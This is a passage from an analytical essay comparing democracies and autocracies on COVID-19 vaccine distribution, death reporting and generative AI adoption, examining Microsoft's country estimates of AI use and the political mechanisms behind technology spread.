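An invented example shows how much this matters. Two countries each have a million people, including 50,000 over 80, and everyone eventually catches the virus. Without a vaccine, it kills 10 per cent of the over-80s and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The vaccine cuts each person's risk of death by 90 per cent.

| | Country A | Country B |
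|---|---|---|
| Over-80s vaccinated | 50% | 95% |
| Everyone else vaccinated | 90% | 60% |
| Total coverage | 88% | 62% |
| Deaths | about 2,900 | about 1,200 |

Country A looks far more successful in the correlation studies and has more than twice as many deaths.

Many old people in China and Hong Kong probably went unvaccinated because both places had kept the virus out for so long that the vaccine seemed riskier than the disease. This is a simpler explanation than autocracy, under which retired people can do little to threaten their rulers. Some elected governments also failed to persuade people to get vaccinated. Bulgaria and Romania vaccinated only 30 and 42 per cent of their populations, even though the European Union had ordered vaccines for all its members.

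### Vaccines for other countries

In 2021 rich democracies mostly did not share vaccines generously, which is what the theory of winning coalitions would suggest. Ngo and colleagues cite an estimate that by mid-August 2020 the richest countries, including Britain and the United States, had reserved enough doses to vaccinate each of their residents more than five times. They reserved so many partly because nobody yet knew which vaccines would work. But ordering early also meant that they got doses first, while poorer countries had to wait. On 12 January 2022, according to Aida and Shoji, 67.6 per cent of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with 11.4 per cent in low-income countries. By then rich countries were giving third doses.

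International agencies had set up COVAX, a scheme for pooling vaccine purchases, in April 2020 to prevent this. High-income countries could buy through it at about $11 a dose, while 92 poorer countries paid between $1.60 and $2.00. By mid-January 2022 COVAX had shipped a billion doses to 144 countries. The 92 poorer countries have about four billion people, so even if they had received every dose, only one person in eight could have had a full two-dose course.

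This record may have more to do with wealth than with democracy. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both autocracies, also used their money to get vaccines early. Poor democracies had to wait along with poor autocracies. In Ghana, only 29 per cent of people had two doses by 2023, though vaccine hesitancy and weak health services probably mattered as well by then. Democracy may have helped voters in rich countries get vaccines quickly, but part of that gain came from making voters in poorer democracies wait longer.

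Autocracies supplied many of the countries that were waiting for vaccines. Among the 167 countries that Aida and Shoji studied, 60 used Russia's Sputnik V, and 55 used the vaccine from Sinopharm and 35 the one from Sinovac, both Chinese companies. Oxford/AstraZeneca's vaccine was used in 138 and Pfizer's in 86. Sputnik V went mainly to badly governed countries, while Sinovac's vaccine went to better governed ones. These figures count countries, not doses, so a single small shipment counts as much as a national supply. Russia in particular delivered far fewer doses than it had promised.

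China's government says it had supplied about two billion doses to more than 120 countries and international organisations by the end of 2021, twice what COVAX had shipped by then. China sold most of these doses, so the figure is better evidence of export capacity than of generosity. China's leaders could also export doses with little sacrifice at home, because the country had very few infections while its factories were expanding. Western production lagged behind China's, according to *Democracies are better at managing pandemics than autocracies*, an analysis by the health data company Airfinity.

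India's Serum Institute was making the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine for much of the world, and by April 2021 India had sent about 66 million doses abroad. When a huge wave of infections struck that spring, the government stopped most exports for about half a year, and COVAX lost its main supplier. Whether or not India counts as a democracy, its government needed votes, and voters would hardly have accepted sending so many doses abroad during the wave.

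### Reported deaths and excess deaths

Early comparisons of deaths made democracies look much worse than autocracies. One study, summarised by Transforming Society, estimated that more democratic countries had 71 per cent more deaths per head in the first 100 days of the pandemic, after allowing for differences in exposure to the virus. *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data* (Knutsen and Kolvani, 2022) found that by September 2021 democracies had reported an average of 116 deaths per 100,000 people and autocracies 39.

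Those are the deaths that governments attributed to COVID-19. Excess mortality is harder to manipulate, because it compares deaths from all causes with the number that would normally occur. If a country usually has 10,000 deaths in a month and has 12,000 in a pandemic month, its excess is 2,000. If the government reported only 500 COVID-19 deaths, 1,500 are unexplained. Some of these may be people who could not get treatment for other illnesses, so the gap does not prove that the government lied. But using excess mortality changes how regimes compare.

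| Study | Reported deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Knutsen and Kolvani, up to 175 countries | higher in democracies (correlation 0.43) | slightly lower in democracies (−0.11) |
| Neumayer and Plümper, 93 countries | higher in democracies | lower in democracies, but only weakly significant |
| Landman and Smallman-Raynor, 155 countries | higher in democracies | no significant difference |

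*Does 'Data fudging' explain the autocratic advantage* (Neumayer and Plümper, 2022) also examined the gap between the two counts. It controlled for infections, age, vaccination, income, government effectiveness and the strictness of lockdowns, all of which could create a gap without any dishonesty. After these controls, the most autocratic countries still left about 12.7 more deaths per 100,000 people unreported each month than the most democratic ones, or about 6,350 more a month in a country of 50 million.

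Belarus is a clear case of concealment. It stopped publishing general mortality figures in mid-2020, but hacked passport records later indicated that its excess deaths were about 14 times its official COVID-19 toll. Peru, a democracy, undercounted because it tested too few people. When it widened its definition to include suspected cases, its official toll rose from 69,342 to 180,764. Knutsen and Kolvani found that accurate counts were associated with both democracy and state capacity. Among countries with capable states, democracies also had fewer excess deaths than autocracies. Boräng and colleagues found a similar pattern for electricity, where democracy helped only if corruption was low.

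The estimates of excess deaths also have weaknesses. Many poor countries do not register deaths reliably, so researchers have to predict the totals. Knutsen and Kolvani used estimates from *The Economist*, whose model includes ratings of democracy among its 121 inputs, so part of the relationship between democracy and excess deaths may be built into the data. Neumayer and Plümper used the World Health Organization's predictions for some countries. These take official COVID-19 deaths as an input, so they will be too low where governments hide deaths, which makes the gap between democracies and autocracies look smaller than it is. Landman and Smallman-Raynor (2023), in *The politics of COVID-19*, found that geography and poverty accounted for more of the excess deaths than regime type did. High tolls were concentrated in poor countries in particular regions, including both democracies and autocracies.

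None of these studies is a good test of whether democracies or autocracies distributed vaccines better. Their data end in 2021, and for much of that period most people had not been offered a vaccine, so the results mainly reflect lockdowns, hospitals and the timing of outbreaks. The data also leave out the wave of infections in China after it abandoned zero-COVID in December 2022, when low vaccination among its oldest people mattered most.

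Researchers have no equally good check on vaccination figures. Most of the coverage data come from governments, including some that hid deaths. Almost two years into the pandemic, Turkmenistan had not admitted to any cases of COVID-19, yet its two-dose coverage was 61 per cent in the data that Chakhunashvili and colleagues used, twice Bulgaria's.

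## AI use by country

The best-known figures on AI use by country come from Microsoft, whereas most vaccination data come from governments. Microsoft estimates each country's "AI user share", the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (software such as ChatGPT that writes text or makes images on request) in a given period. Governments cannot inflate this figure by pressuring their statistics offices. But Microsoft observes only part of what people do online, fills the gaps with assumptions, and has the least data on several of the largest autocracies.

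### The latest figures

The latest edition, published on 21 September 2026, ranks 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). Between April and June, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people, roughly a billion, used generative AI, up from 17.8 per cent in the previous quarter.

The table shows some of the leading countries and a few others. Incomes come from *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft's paper on the method. The last column uses V-Dem's classes, in which a closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its government, not even flawed ones.

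| Country | AI user share, April–June 2026 | Income per head | V-Dem class |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% | $49,000 | closed autocracy |
| Singapore | 64.3% | $85,000 | electoral autocracy |
| Ireland | 49.9% | $104,000 | democracy |
| France | 49.6% | $45,000 | democracy |
| Norway | 49.4% | $88,000 | democracy |
| Qatar | 43.5% | $80,000 | closed autocracy |
| South Korea | 40.6% | $33,000 | democracy |
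| United States | 33.0% | $83,000 | democracy |
| Germany | 32.3% | $54,000 | democracy |
| Saudi Arabia | 31.4% | $32,000 | closed autocracy |
| Japan | 24.7% | $34,000 | democracy |

News outlets report different rates of AI use in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Phoenix's Chinese article *Microsoft report: global working-age AI adoption reaches 18.8%* (2026) gives 70.1 per cent, while the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *The UAE leads the world in using generative AI with 73.3%* (2026) and the Thai news service RYT9's *Microsoft reports that global Gen AI use keeps rising* (2026) give 73.3 per cent.

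The higher figure for the UAE, 73.3 per cent, is right. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives 70.1 per cent for the first quarter, so the Chinese article evidently repeated the old number. Jassem (2026), in *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption*, also reported that the UAE had moved further ahead of Singapore. Its lead was 6.7 points in the first quarter. A figure of 73.3 per cent increases that lead to 9 points, whereas 70.1 would have reduced it to 5.8.

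### How Microsoft makes the estimate

Misra and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. They take usage records from Windows computers whose owners share them with Microsoft, and drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity in a month. They then work out what share of the remaining users visited an AI tool.
2. Where unusually few people share their records, they blend the country's figure with the world average. The fewer who share, the more the world average counts.
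3. They estimate how many people have a computer or tablet, from the number of active devices per working-age person.
4. They estimate use on phones, which they cannot observe, from the ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic in each country.
5. They add the computer and phone shares and subtract an estimate of the people who appear in both.

Suppose that 40 per cent of a country's Windows users visit AI tools and that 55 per cent of its working-age people have a computer. The share of working-age people using AI on a computer is 22 per cent (0.40 × 0.55). If phones carry as much traffic as computers, the share using AI on a phone is also 22 per cent. Misra and colleagues assume that using AI on one device makes a person neither more nor less likely to use it on the other, so about 5 per cent of people (0.22 × 0.22) use it on both. The AI user share is 22 + 22 − 5 = 39 per cent.

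In reality, people who use ChatGPT on a computer are more likely than others to use it on a phone. Misra and colleagues acknowledge this and expect a slight overestimate, but the error could be large. If everyone in the example who used it on a phone also used it on a computer, the true share would be 22 per cent, not 39. By the same arithmetic, the UAE's 73 per cent could be as low as 48. The UAE would probably still lead, because the other countries' figures would fall too.

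The threshold for counting as a user is also low. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), one visit to any of 19 AI tools in the period is enough, and the 90-minute rule covers all computer activity, not just time spent with AI. Some news reports get this wrong, such as Ata's *UAE tops global rankings in AI adoption in the workplace*, which said that 59.4 per cent of the country's working-age population used AI tools daily. That figure included people who had tried one once.

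The second step probably understates AI use in some democracies. Misra and colleagues say that the countries where most users refuse to share their records are mainly in parts of Europe. If 40 per cent of Windows users in such a country use AI, the world average is 20 per cent, and users there share their records half as often as the world average, the adjusted figure is 30 per cent. The step therefore lowers the ranking of countries where few users share their records and AI use is above average, as it is in most of Europe.

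### Where the records are thin

The other large gaps in the data are mostly in autocracies. Microsoft has limited records from Russia, Iran and parts of China, and warns that its estimates there may be incomplete. American sanctions restrict what it can do in Iran, and it suspended new sales in Russia in 2022. Its list of 19 tools includes the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen, but not Doubao, one of the most popular in China.

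Misra and colleagues estimated that China had about 195 million AI users by mid-2025, or 20 per cent of its working-age population. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state agency, counted 515 million at about the same time. The agency surveys internet users of all ages, may count a broader set of products, and belongs to a government eager to show progress. But a survey can reach people missing from the Microsoft records used for the lower estimate, so the true number may well be nearer the official one. Ross found that gaps in the data on child deaths concealed the success of some autocracies, and gaps in Microsoft's records could similarly conceal AI use in China.

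Many African countries have no national estimate of their own. When a country has too few users in the records or fewer than 2 million people, Misra and colleagues group it with its neighbours, if they can, and give the whole group the same figure. They did this for 36 of the 147 economies in the first half of 2025, 29 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Ghana, an electoral democracy, and Mali, under military rule, both have 8.71 per cent because both belong to the West African group. Nigeria, with over 200 million people, has the same figure.

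These averages can produce absurd results. Misra and colleagues also divide each country's AI user share by the share of its people who are online. For Uganda, they divide the East African average of 6.4 per cent by an internet rate of under 10 per cent, which implies that 66 per cent of Ugandans online use AI, compared with 61 per cent of internet users in Singapore. Countries assigned a regional average can't be used to compare regimes, because the average hides any differences in how their governments behave.

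### What other sources show

Surveys of Americans find far more AI users than Microsoft does. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in a national survey in August 2024 that almost 40 per cent of people aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. Microsoft's estimate for the United States, based on records from late 2024 to mid-2025, is 26 per cent. People may exaggerate their use in surveys, but Microsoft can easily miss people who use AI only on a phone or inside another program.

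There is a similar gap in South Korea. In the survey reported in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), 51.8 per cent of Korean workers used generative AI for work. About 70 per cent of working-age Koreans have a job, so these workers alone would be about 36 per cent of the working-age population. Microsoft's estimate for the whole country, including students and others without jobs, was lower, at 30.7 per cent in the second half of 2025.

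Survey figures for Europe are lower than Microsoft's. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) covers workers in 35 countries in 2024 and finds that use ranged from under 3 per cent to about a quarter of the workforce. Microsoft's estimates for several European countries a few months later were above 35 per cent. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the survey asked about use at work, Microsoft counts any visit, and use was growing fast. In the survey's favour, its results closely match what companies told the EU's statistical office about their own use of AI, with a correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country.

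An AI company has exact counts only of its own accounts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that users of its individual plans became more spread out across the world. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, so its records, like Microsoft's, omit these autocracies.

Web traffic is another possible source, and the OECD uses it in *How people are using GenAI chatbots*. Traffic figures count visits, so a few heavy users can distort them in a small country. Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis ranked highest in the World Bank's comparison of ChatGPT traffic per internet user.

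Misra and colleagues checked their results against Google searches for "ChatGPT". They argue that the two agree, because poorer countries such as Pakistan, Nepal and Sri Lanka rank high in search interest. But Sri Lanka is an odd example, because they estimate that only 12 per cent of Sri Lankans online use AI, well below the average of 20 per cent in most other countries.

All these sources show higher AI use in rich countries. Their estimates differ by a factor of two or more for some countries, so a 5-point gap between two countries in Microsoft's ranking is not reliable evidence that one is ahead.

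### Democracies and autocracies in the ranking

The top two countries in the ranking are autocracies, but most of those just below them are democracies. In the first quarter of 2026, 21 of the top 25 economies were democracies by V-Dem's classification. The other four were the UAE, Singapore, Qatar and Hungary. Saudi Arabia reached 25th place in the second quarter. Only about half the world's countries are democracies, so their large share of the top 25 seems to support the claim that democracies spread AI more widely.

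Income could explain most of that, however. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI user share and income per head, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The table therefore compares countries of similar income in the first half of 2025, using the incomes and user shares in their paper and V-Dem's classification of democracies and autocracies. It omits countries that have only a regional average, and Malaysia and Mexico, which are close to V-Dem's line between the two.

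| Income per head | 24 or 15 democracies, average | 5 or 7 autocracies, average | Autocracies without the exceptional cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $30,000 | 32% | 39% | 26%, without the UAE and Singapore |
| $10,000 to $30,000 | 21% | 17% | 19%, without China and Russia |

Among the rich countries, autocracies lead democracies by 7 points in AI use, but that lead depends entirely on the UAE and Singapore. Without them, the only autocracies left are three Gulf monarchies, and democracies lead by 6 points. There is no good reason to exclude the UAE and Singapore, but a result that reverses without two small countries doesn't show that autocracies in general have higher use. In the middle group, democracies lead by 4 points, but half of that lead disappears without China and Russia, where Microsoft's records are weakest.

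Poorer countries show no clear pattern either. At around $4,000 a head, AI use was higher in autocratic Vietnam (21 per cent) and Jordan (25 per cent) than in democratic Bolivia (11 per cent) and Sri Lanka (6 per cent). At $6,000 to $8,000, it was higher in democratic Jamaica, Colombia and South Africa (19 to 22 per cent) than in autocratic Azerbaijan (14 per cent) and Belarus (8 per cent). South Africa has since risen to 23.1 per cent, ranking 46th of the 147 economies, according to IT-Online.

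Percentage growth rates overstate autocracies' gains in AI use, because a large percentage increase in a small share adds few percentage points. Microsoft lists the 15 economies where the share of people using AI grew by the largest percentage between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and at least 11 of them are autocracies, including Iran, Laos, Belarus and Russia. In Laos the share grew by 31 per cent, from 6 to about 8 per cent of people. In Norway it grew by only 7 per cent, but that added over 3 percentage points. Iran and Russia are also among the countries where Microsoft can hardly observe AI use.

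The ranking cannot show whether regime type caused these differences. It covers less than two years, and few countries have changed regime since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Researchers therefore cannot use country fixed effects and can only compare countries at one moment. Stier's work on the internet is another reason for caution, because democracies' early lead there faded within two decades.

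No study seems to have tested whether regime type predicts how many people use AI. The closest one is about attitudes. Unver and Ertan's *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* examines whether autocracies import their AI products from China and democracies theirs from the United States, and finds that both countries export to both kinds of regime. But a government's purchase of a surveillance system doesn't show whether its citizens use AI. A direct test would be fairly easy to start, because Microsoft publishes its country figures. It would have to exclude the regional averages and treat the estimates for China, Russia and Iran as nearly unknown.

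### What governments have done

In most countries, companies offer a basic chatbot free to anyone with an internet connection. Governments have therefore done less to supply AI than they did to supply electricity or vaccines. They have mostly provided training and paid versions, used AI in public offices, or blocked particular services.

**United Arab Emirates.** The government appointed the world's first minister for artificial intelligence in October 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* also credits the country's special visas for AI specialists, test schemes that let companies try products under relaxed rules, and guidelines based on broad principles. State schools began teaching AI as a subject in 2025, from kindergarten up. In May 2025 some newspapers reported that every resident would get the paid version of ChatGPT free, but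 OpenAI had announced only a partnership to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

**Singapore.** The government has long paid part of the cost of adult training, and in its 2026 budget it promised citizens who take selected AI courses six months of free access to paid AI tools. It also funds SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages. Microsoft (2026) attributes the lead of Singapore and the UAE to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI, but gives the same explanation for Norway, Ireland, France and Spain.

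**China.** The state promotes domestic AI and keeps most foreign AI out. Since 2023 companies have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and keep their answers within political limits. The national internet filter blocks ChatGPT unless users bypass it with a tool, and OpenAI has also blocked connections from China since 2024. In August 2025 the central government set a target of over 70 per cent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. Many local governments put DeepSeek's models into their public services within weeks of the company's success in January 2025, and Beijing's schools must now teach at least eight hours of AI a year.

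The clearest case of a sudden rise in use under an autocracy followed DeepSeek's launch in China. Microsoft estimates that China's AI user share rose from 8 to 20 per cent in a few months, while the American share stayed at about 25 per cent. A private company caused the rise with a free and capable product, though the state had kept its American rivals out of the market. Microsoft finds that, outside China, DeepSeek is strongest in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American services are restricted or absent, and that it is spreading in Africa.

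**South Korea.** The country passed a general law on AI, set up a National AI Strategy Committee and announced $1.2 billion for AI education, according to The Decoder. Lee Jae-myung won the 2025 presidential election after promising a free Korean AI service for every citizen. The theory of winning coalitions predicts such promises from politicians who need millions of votes. South Korea's user share grew from 26 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 37 per cent in early 2026, but the promise can't explain most of this rise, because Koreans took up ChatGPT, an American product. Microsoft notes that ChatGPT use jumped there after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean.

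**Estonia.** In September 2025 Estonia started the AI Leap programme, which offers free AI tools to about 20,000 pupils in their last years of school and trains about 3,000 teachers. It is one of the few attempts by an elected government to reach a whole age group, regardless of family income. Estonia has 1.4 million people, below the 2 million minimum for Microsoft's ranking, so the ranking will not show whether the programme works.

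**United States.** The federal government has concentrated on AI access for its own staff and has mainly left it to companies to give the public access. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to sell ChatGPT to federal agencies for a dollar per agency for one year. Some public institutions have gone further, such as California State University, which bought access for about 460,000 students. The United States develops many of the leading models but ranks only 21st in AI use.

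Democracies also block AI services. Italy's privacy regulator stopped ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and ordered a block on DeepSeek in January 2025. South Korea suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app for about two months that year. Both countries acted over the handling of personal data, and companies could get the bans lifted by changing their practices, as OpenAI did in Italy. China's restrictions, by contrast, are permanent and concern what a chatbot may say.

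It is unclear how much any of these programmes raised AI use. Nobody seems to have compared people who got free access with similar people who did not, and Microsoft offered its explanations after it knew which countries were ahead. AI use grew by 34 per cent in Japan and 36 per cent in Thailand between mid-2025 and early 2026, although the two countries have quite different governments.

### Migrants, the poor and speakers of smaller languages

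A high national share can still leave out whole groups, and the UAE is the hardest case to judge. About nine in ten of its residents are foreign citizens, including bankers and engineers but also a very large number of builders, drivers, cleaners and domestic workers. Even if citizens are 10 per cent of the working-age population and all of them use AI, the remaining 63 points of the 73 per cent national share must come from foreigners, so at least 70 per cent of working-age foreigners would have to use it too.

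That is doubtful, though it would be a remarkable achievement by a government that does not need those workers' votes. Many of them come from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, where Microsoft's estimates of AI use ranged from 6 to 14 per cent in 2025. They usually have a phone but no computer, and Microsoft does not observe phones. Its estimate starts from Windows users, many of whom work in offices, and the third step can extend their habits to everyone else. That step treats a country in the top tenth for devices per person as if every adult had a device, although one office worker may have two. If the UAE is in the top tenth, its figure may reflect AI use among office workers better than among construction workers.

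Lack of internet access explains a large part of the shortfall in AI use among poorer countries. Microsoft divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South.

| Early 2026 | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

About 31 per cent of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its internet users kept using AI at the current rate, about 21 per cent of its people would use AI. That would close nearly half of the 12-point gap in overall AI use. The gap widened slightly to 12.6 points in the second quarter. The factors that helped or held back the spread of electricity and the internet under different regimes therefore still affect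 who can use AI.

In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own estimates, Misra and colleagues found that an average of 23 per cent of people online used AI, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere. In Zambia, 34 per cent of people online used it, compared with 12 per cent of the whole population. They conclude that lack of access limits AI use in these countries more than lack of interest does. But Zambians who are already online are likely to be richer and better educated than those who are not, so new internet users may take up AI more slowly.

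Differences within rich countries are large too. In the Korean survey, use was highest among workers in their twenties and thirties, rose with income, and was much lower among manual, sales and service workers than among professionals, managers and office staff. In Europe, *From Exposure to Adoption* finds that the best predictor of a country's use is the share of its workers who are at a computer nearly all the time. Men were more likely than women in the same occupation to use generative AI, especially in jobs where it is most useful. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports wide differences between American states and counties. These are all democracies, so elections have not evened out the early use of AI.

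AI use also depends on how well models work in a country's language, which companies influence more than governments do. On a common test of knowledge, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2023 scored 70 per cent in English and 50 per cent in Japanese. A 2024 model narrowed the gap to 9 points, and GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English on a harder test. Microsoft thinks these improvements are one reason AI use has grown so fast in Japan and South Korea.

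The multilingual test that Microsoft cites covers 14 languages other than English, out of about 7,000 in the world. Most are languages of large or rich countries, though Swahili and Yoruba are included. The test covers Hindi and Bengali but not Urdu, Nepali or Malayalam, which many workers in the Gulf speak. Companies have little commercial reason to improve AI in languages whose speakers are few or poor. Public projects such as Singapore's SEA-LION can fill some of the gap, but there are no cross-national figures on how many speakers of smaller languages use AI under any kind of government.

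### Trust

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) compared nationally representative surveys from 47 countries, carried out in 2024 and 2025, with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. People in more democratic countries were less willing to accept AI, trusted it less and thought it less trustworthy. This association shrank but did not disappear when they controlled for other differences between countries. They also found that democracy partly explains why people in emerging economies accept AI more readily than people in rich ones.

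Other surveys find gaps in the same direction. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey by a public relations firm, about 67 per cent of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with an average of 32 per cent in the United States and Western Europe, according to Middle East AI News. Part of this gap may come from how people answer, since some may hesitate to tell a stranger that they distrust AI when their government promotes it as a national project. Edelman also surveys people online, so its samples in poorer countries leave out people without internet access, who have probably never used a chatbot.

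How much people in a country trust AI is a poor guide to how much they use it. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey that asked whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The table compares the answers with Microsoft's estimates of AI use in the first half of 2025.

| Country | More benefits than drawbacks | AI user share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 83% | 15% |
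| Indonesia | 80% | 12% |
| Thailand | 77% | 9% |
| Canada | 40% | 34% |
| United States | 39% | 26% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 36% |

People in the Netherlands, who are sceptical of AI, were four times as likely to use it as people in Thailand, who are enthusiastic about it. The Ipsos samples in China, Indonesia and Thailand are more urban and educated than the population, which exaggerates enthusiasm there, and Microsoft probably undercounts users in China. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse the pattern. The Dutch are much richer than the Thais and nearly all online, which evidently matters more than whether they approve of AI. Trust might still make a difference among countries with similar incomes. The UAE has both high trust and very high use, but people who use a product often come to trust it, so it is uncertain which caused the other.

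## Which mechanisms carry over to AI

Microsoft's estimates cover less than two years, which is too short to show whether elected governments spread AI more widely than unelected ones. But each result about the older technologies depended partly on some property of the technology, such as who paid for it or whether voters noticed its arrival. Where AI has the same property, the result may repeat.

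| | Electricity | Telephones | Internet | Childhood vaccines | COVID-19 vaccines | AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | Mostly state utilities | State monopolies, then competing mobile firms | Telephone companies, then competing firms | Drug companies and public clinics | Drug companies and public clinics | Private firms, mostly American and Chinese |
| Who paid? | Governments and customers | Subscribers | Subscribers | Governments and donors | Mostly governments | Users, employers and investors |
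| Could voters see and credit it? | Yes | Partly | Partly | Hardly | Yes | Hardly |
| Did it threaten rulers? | No | Slightly | Yes | No | No | Partly, but it also serves them |
| Did it have incumbents? | Minor ones | Telegraph companies | Telephone monopolies | No | No | Workers and professions |
| Which regime did better on adoption? | Long-lived democracies on places lit; unclear on homes connected | Neither clearly | Democracies at first, then neither | Autocracies in middle-income countries, neither in poor ones | Democracies early on, by some methods | Neither clearly, at similar incomes |
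| Which did better on distribution? | Mixed | Little evidence | Democracies, which exclude fewer people | Little evidence | Mixed | No evidence yet |

Six technologies are too few to show which property mattered, because any two of them differ in several ways. But democracies' best adoption result is for electricity, which governments largely paid for and voters could see, and their worst is for childhood vaccines, which voters hardly notice. COVID-19 vaccines fit this pattern less well, because democracies' early lead faded even though voters were watching closely. AI most resembles the internet, which companies sold to paying customers.

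### Votes for visible connections

Politicians can win votes by bringing a power line to a village because residents can see who provided it. The government's role is less visible when most people start using a chatbot, because they already have a phone and a connection, and a company, often a foreign one, supplies the rest. Politicians can still take credit for the older networks that AI runs on, such as power lines and mobile masts. About a third of people in poorer countries do not use the internet, and for them access to AI also depends on the politics of extending these networks.

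Another difference is that most of the cost of a rural power line comes at the start, whereas a model uses chips and electricity for every question it answers. A government that wanted to please voters with AI would have to pay for it year after year. In South Korea, a $20 monthly subscription for each of the roughly 36 million people of working age would cost about $8.6 billion a year, seven times what the government announced for AI education. A bulk discount or a smaller model would reduce the cost. But a government that offers AI below cost may end up rationing it, as Bihar's electricity utility did with the power it sold at a popular price.

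If this mechanism carried over to AI, democracies would give away more of it than autocracies of similar income, and the offers would come shortly before elections. The offers would also suit middle-income voters better than the poorest, who may have no device. Lee Jae-myung's campaign promise of a free Korean service fits the prediction. But Singapore's government also pays for some citizens' subscriptions, even though it runs little risk of losing an election. With only one case on each side, the evidence is weak.

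### Competition between suppliers

Mobile phones spread mostly through competing firms, each of which had to build masts. An AI company can serve a country from a data centre on another continent, so the number of competitors depends mainly on how many the government admits.

AI companies face plenty of competition for now. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). It is an open-weight model, so anyone may download its trained parameters and run it. Several companies can therefore sell access to it, and none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January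 2026.

Buyers have switched quickly to Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many different models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that these models had under 2 per cent of the platform's traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. The second figure leaves out smaller models, so the two are not strictly comparable. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly software developers, who compare prices more carefully than casual chatbot users. Still, they can change supplier more easily than most telephone customers ever could.

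If competition decides access, AI use should follow the number and price of the services on offer, and regime type should matter little once those are taken into account. The UAE and Singapore both admit foreign services and lead the ranking. China shut American companies out but let many domestic ones compete. Countries with few foreign or domestic services, such as Iran, would be the most useful test, but Microsoft has the least data on them. In Cervellati and colleagues' data, opening to trade went with less new technology under autocracy, so the UAE may be an exception.

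### Workers and professions as incumbents

In Comin and Hobijn's account, a new technology meets resistance when it has a close predecessor whose owners can pay for barriers against it. AI's closest predecessor is often a worker, such as a translator, a radiologist or a junior lawyer. Many of these workers belong to professions that already have legal barriers, such as the rule that only a licensed doctor may prescribe drugs.

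This changes the model to democracy's disadvantage. Comin and Hobijn assume that a barrier loses legislators votes, because their voters want the new technology. But workers have far more votes than the telegraph companies that opposed the telephone. In the earlier invented example, a period in office is worth 10 to legislators, and getting round the courts costs them 3. If protecting jobs raises their chance of re-election from 0.6 to 0.7, they gain 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2 from passing the barrier, so the lobby has to offer them only 1. In an autocracy it still has to offer 3. Elections could therefore make it cheaper to block AI, although they made it more expensive to block the telephone.

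Some laws that restrict AI may protect both an occupation and the public, which makes their motives hard to separate. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with the support of the state's association of social workers. The law protects therapists' work, and it may also protect patients, because chatbots have given dangerous advice to people in distress.

So far resistance hasn't kept AI out of the jobs it could affect most. *From Exposure to Adoption* compared occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with, and in all 35 European countries it covered, workers in the more exposed jobs were more likely to use AI. The link was statistically significant everywhere except Romania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Kosovo, where few workers used AI at all. In one version of the test, the share of workers using AI was about 12 percentage points higher in jobs that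 scored 20 points higher on a 100-point exposure scale, or 5 points higher after controlling for schooling, computer use and type of workplace. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* found the same pattern among Korean occupations.

However, a translator may use a chatbot every day and still want a law against replacing translators, so high use does not rule out successful lobbying later. Nearly all these countries are also democracies, so there are few autocracies to compare them with. Autocrats may have their own reasons to protect workers. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes job losses from AI as a sensitive topic in China, where the government has no comprehensive national policy to offset them.

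Researchers could test this with Comin and Hobijn's method by comparing AI use in licensed occupations, such as medicine and law, with use in unlicensed ones, such as marketing, within each country. If incumbents slow adoption and elections help them do so, licensed occupations should lag further behind in democracies than in autocracies.

### Fear of free information

Chatbots are less useful to organisers than the internet was because they don't connect users with each other. They can still tell people things that a censor would have removed, but a government can supervise a few AI companies much more easily than millions of websites. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that companies in China had filed more than 700 generative AI models with the internet regulator by the end of 2025, and that each service offered to the public needs a security assessment first.

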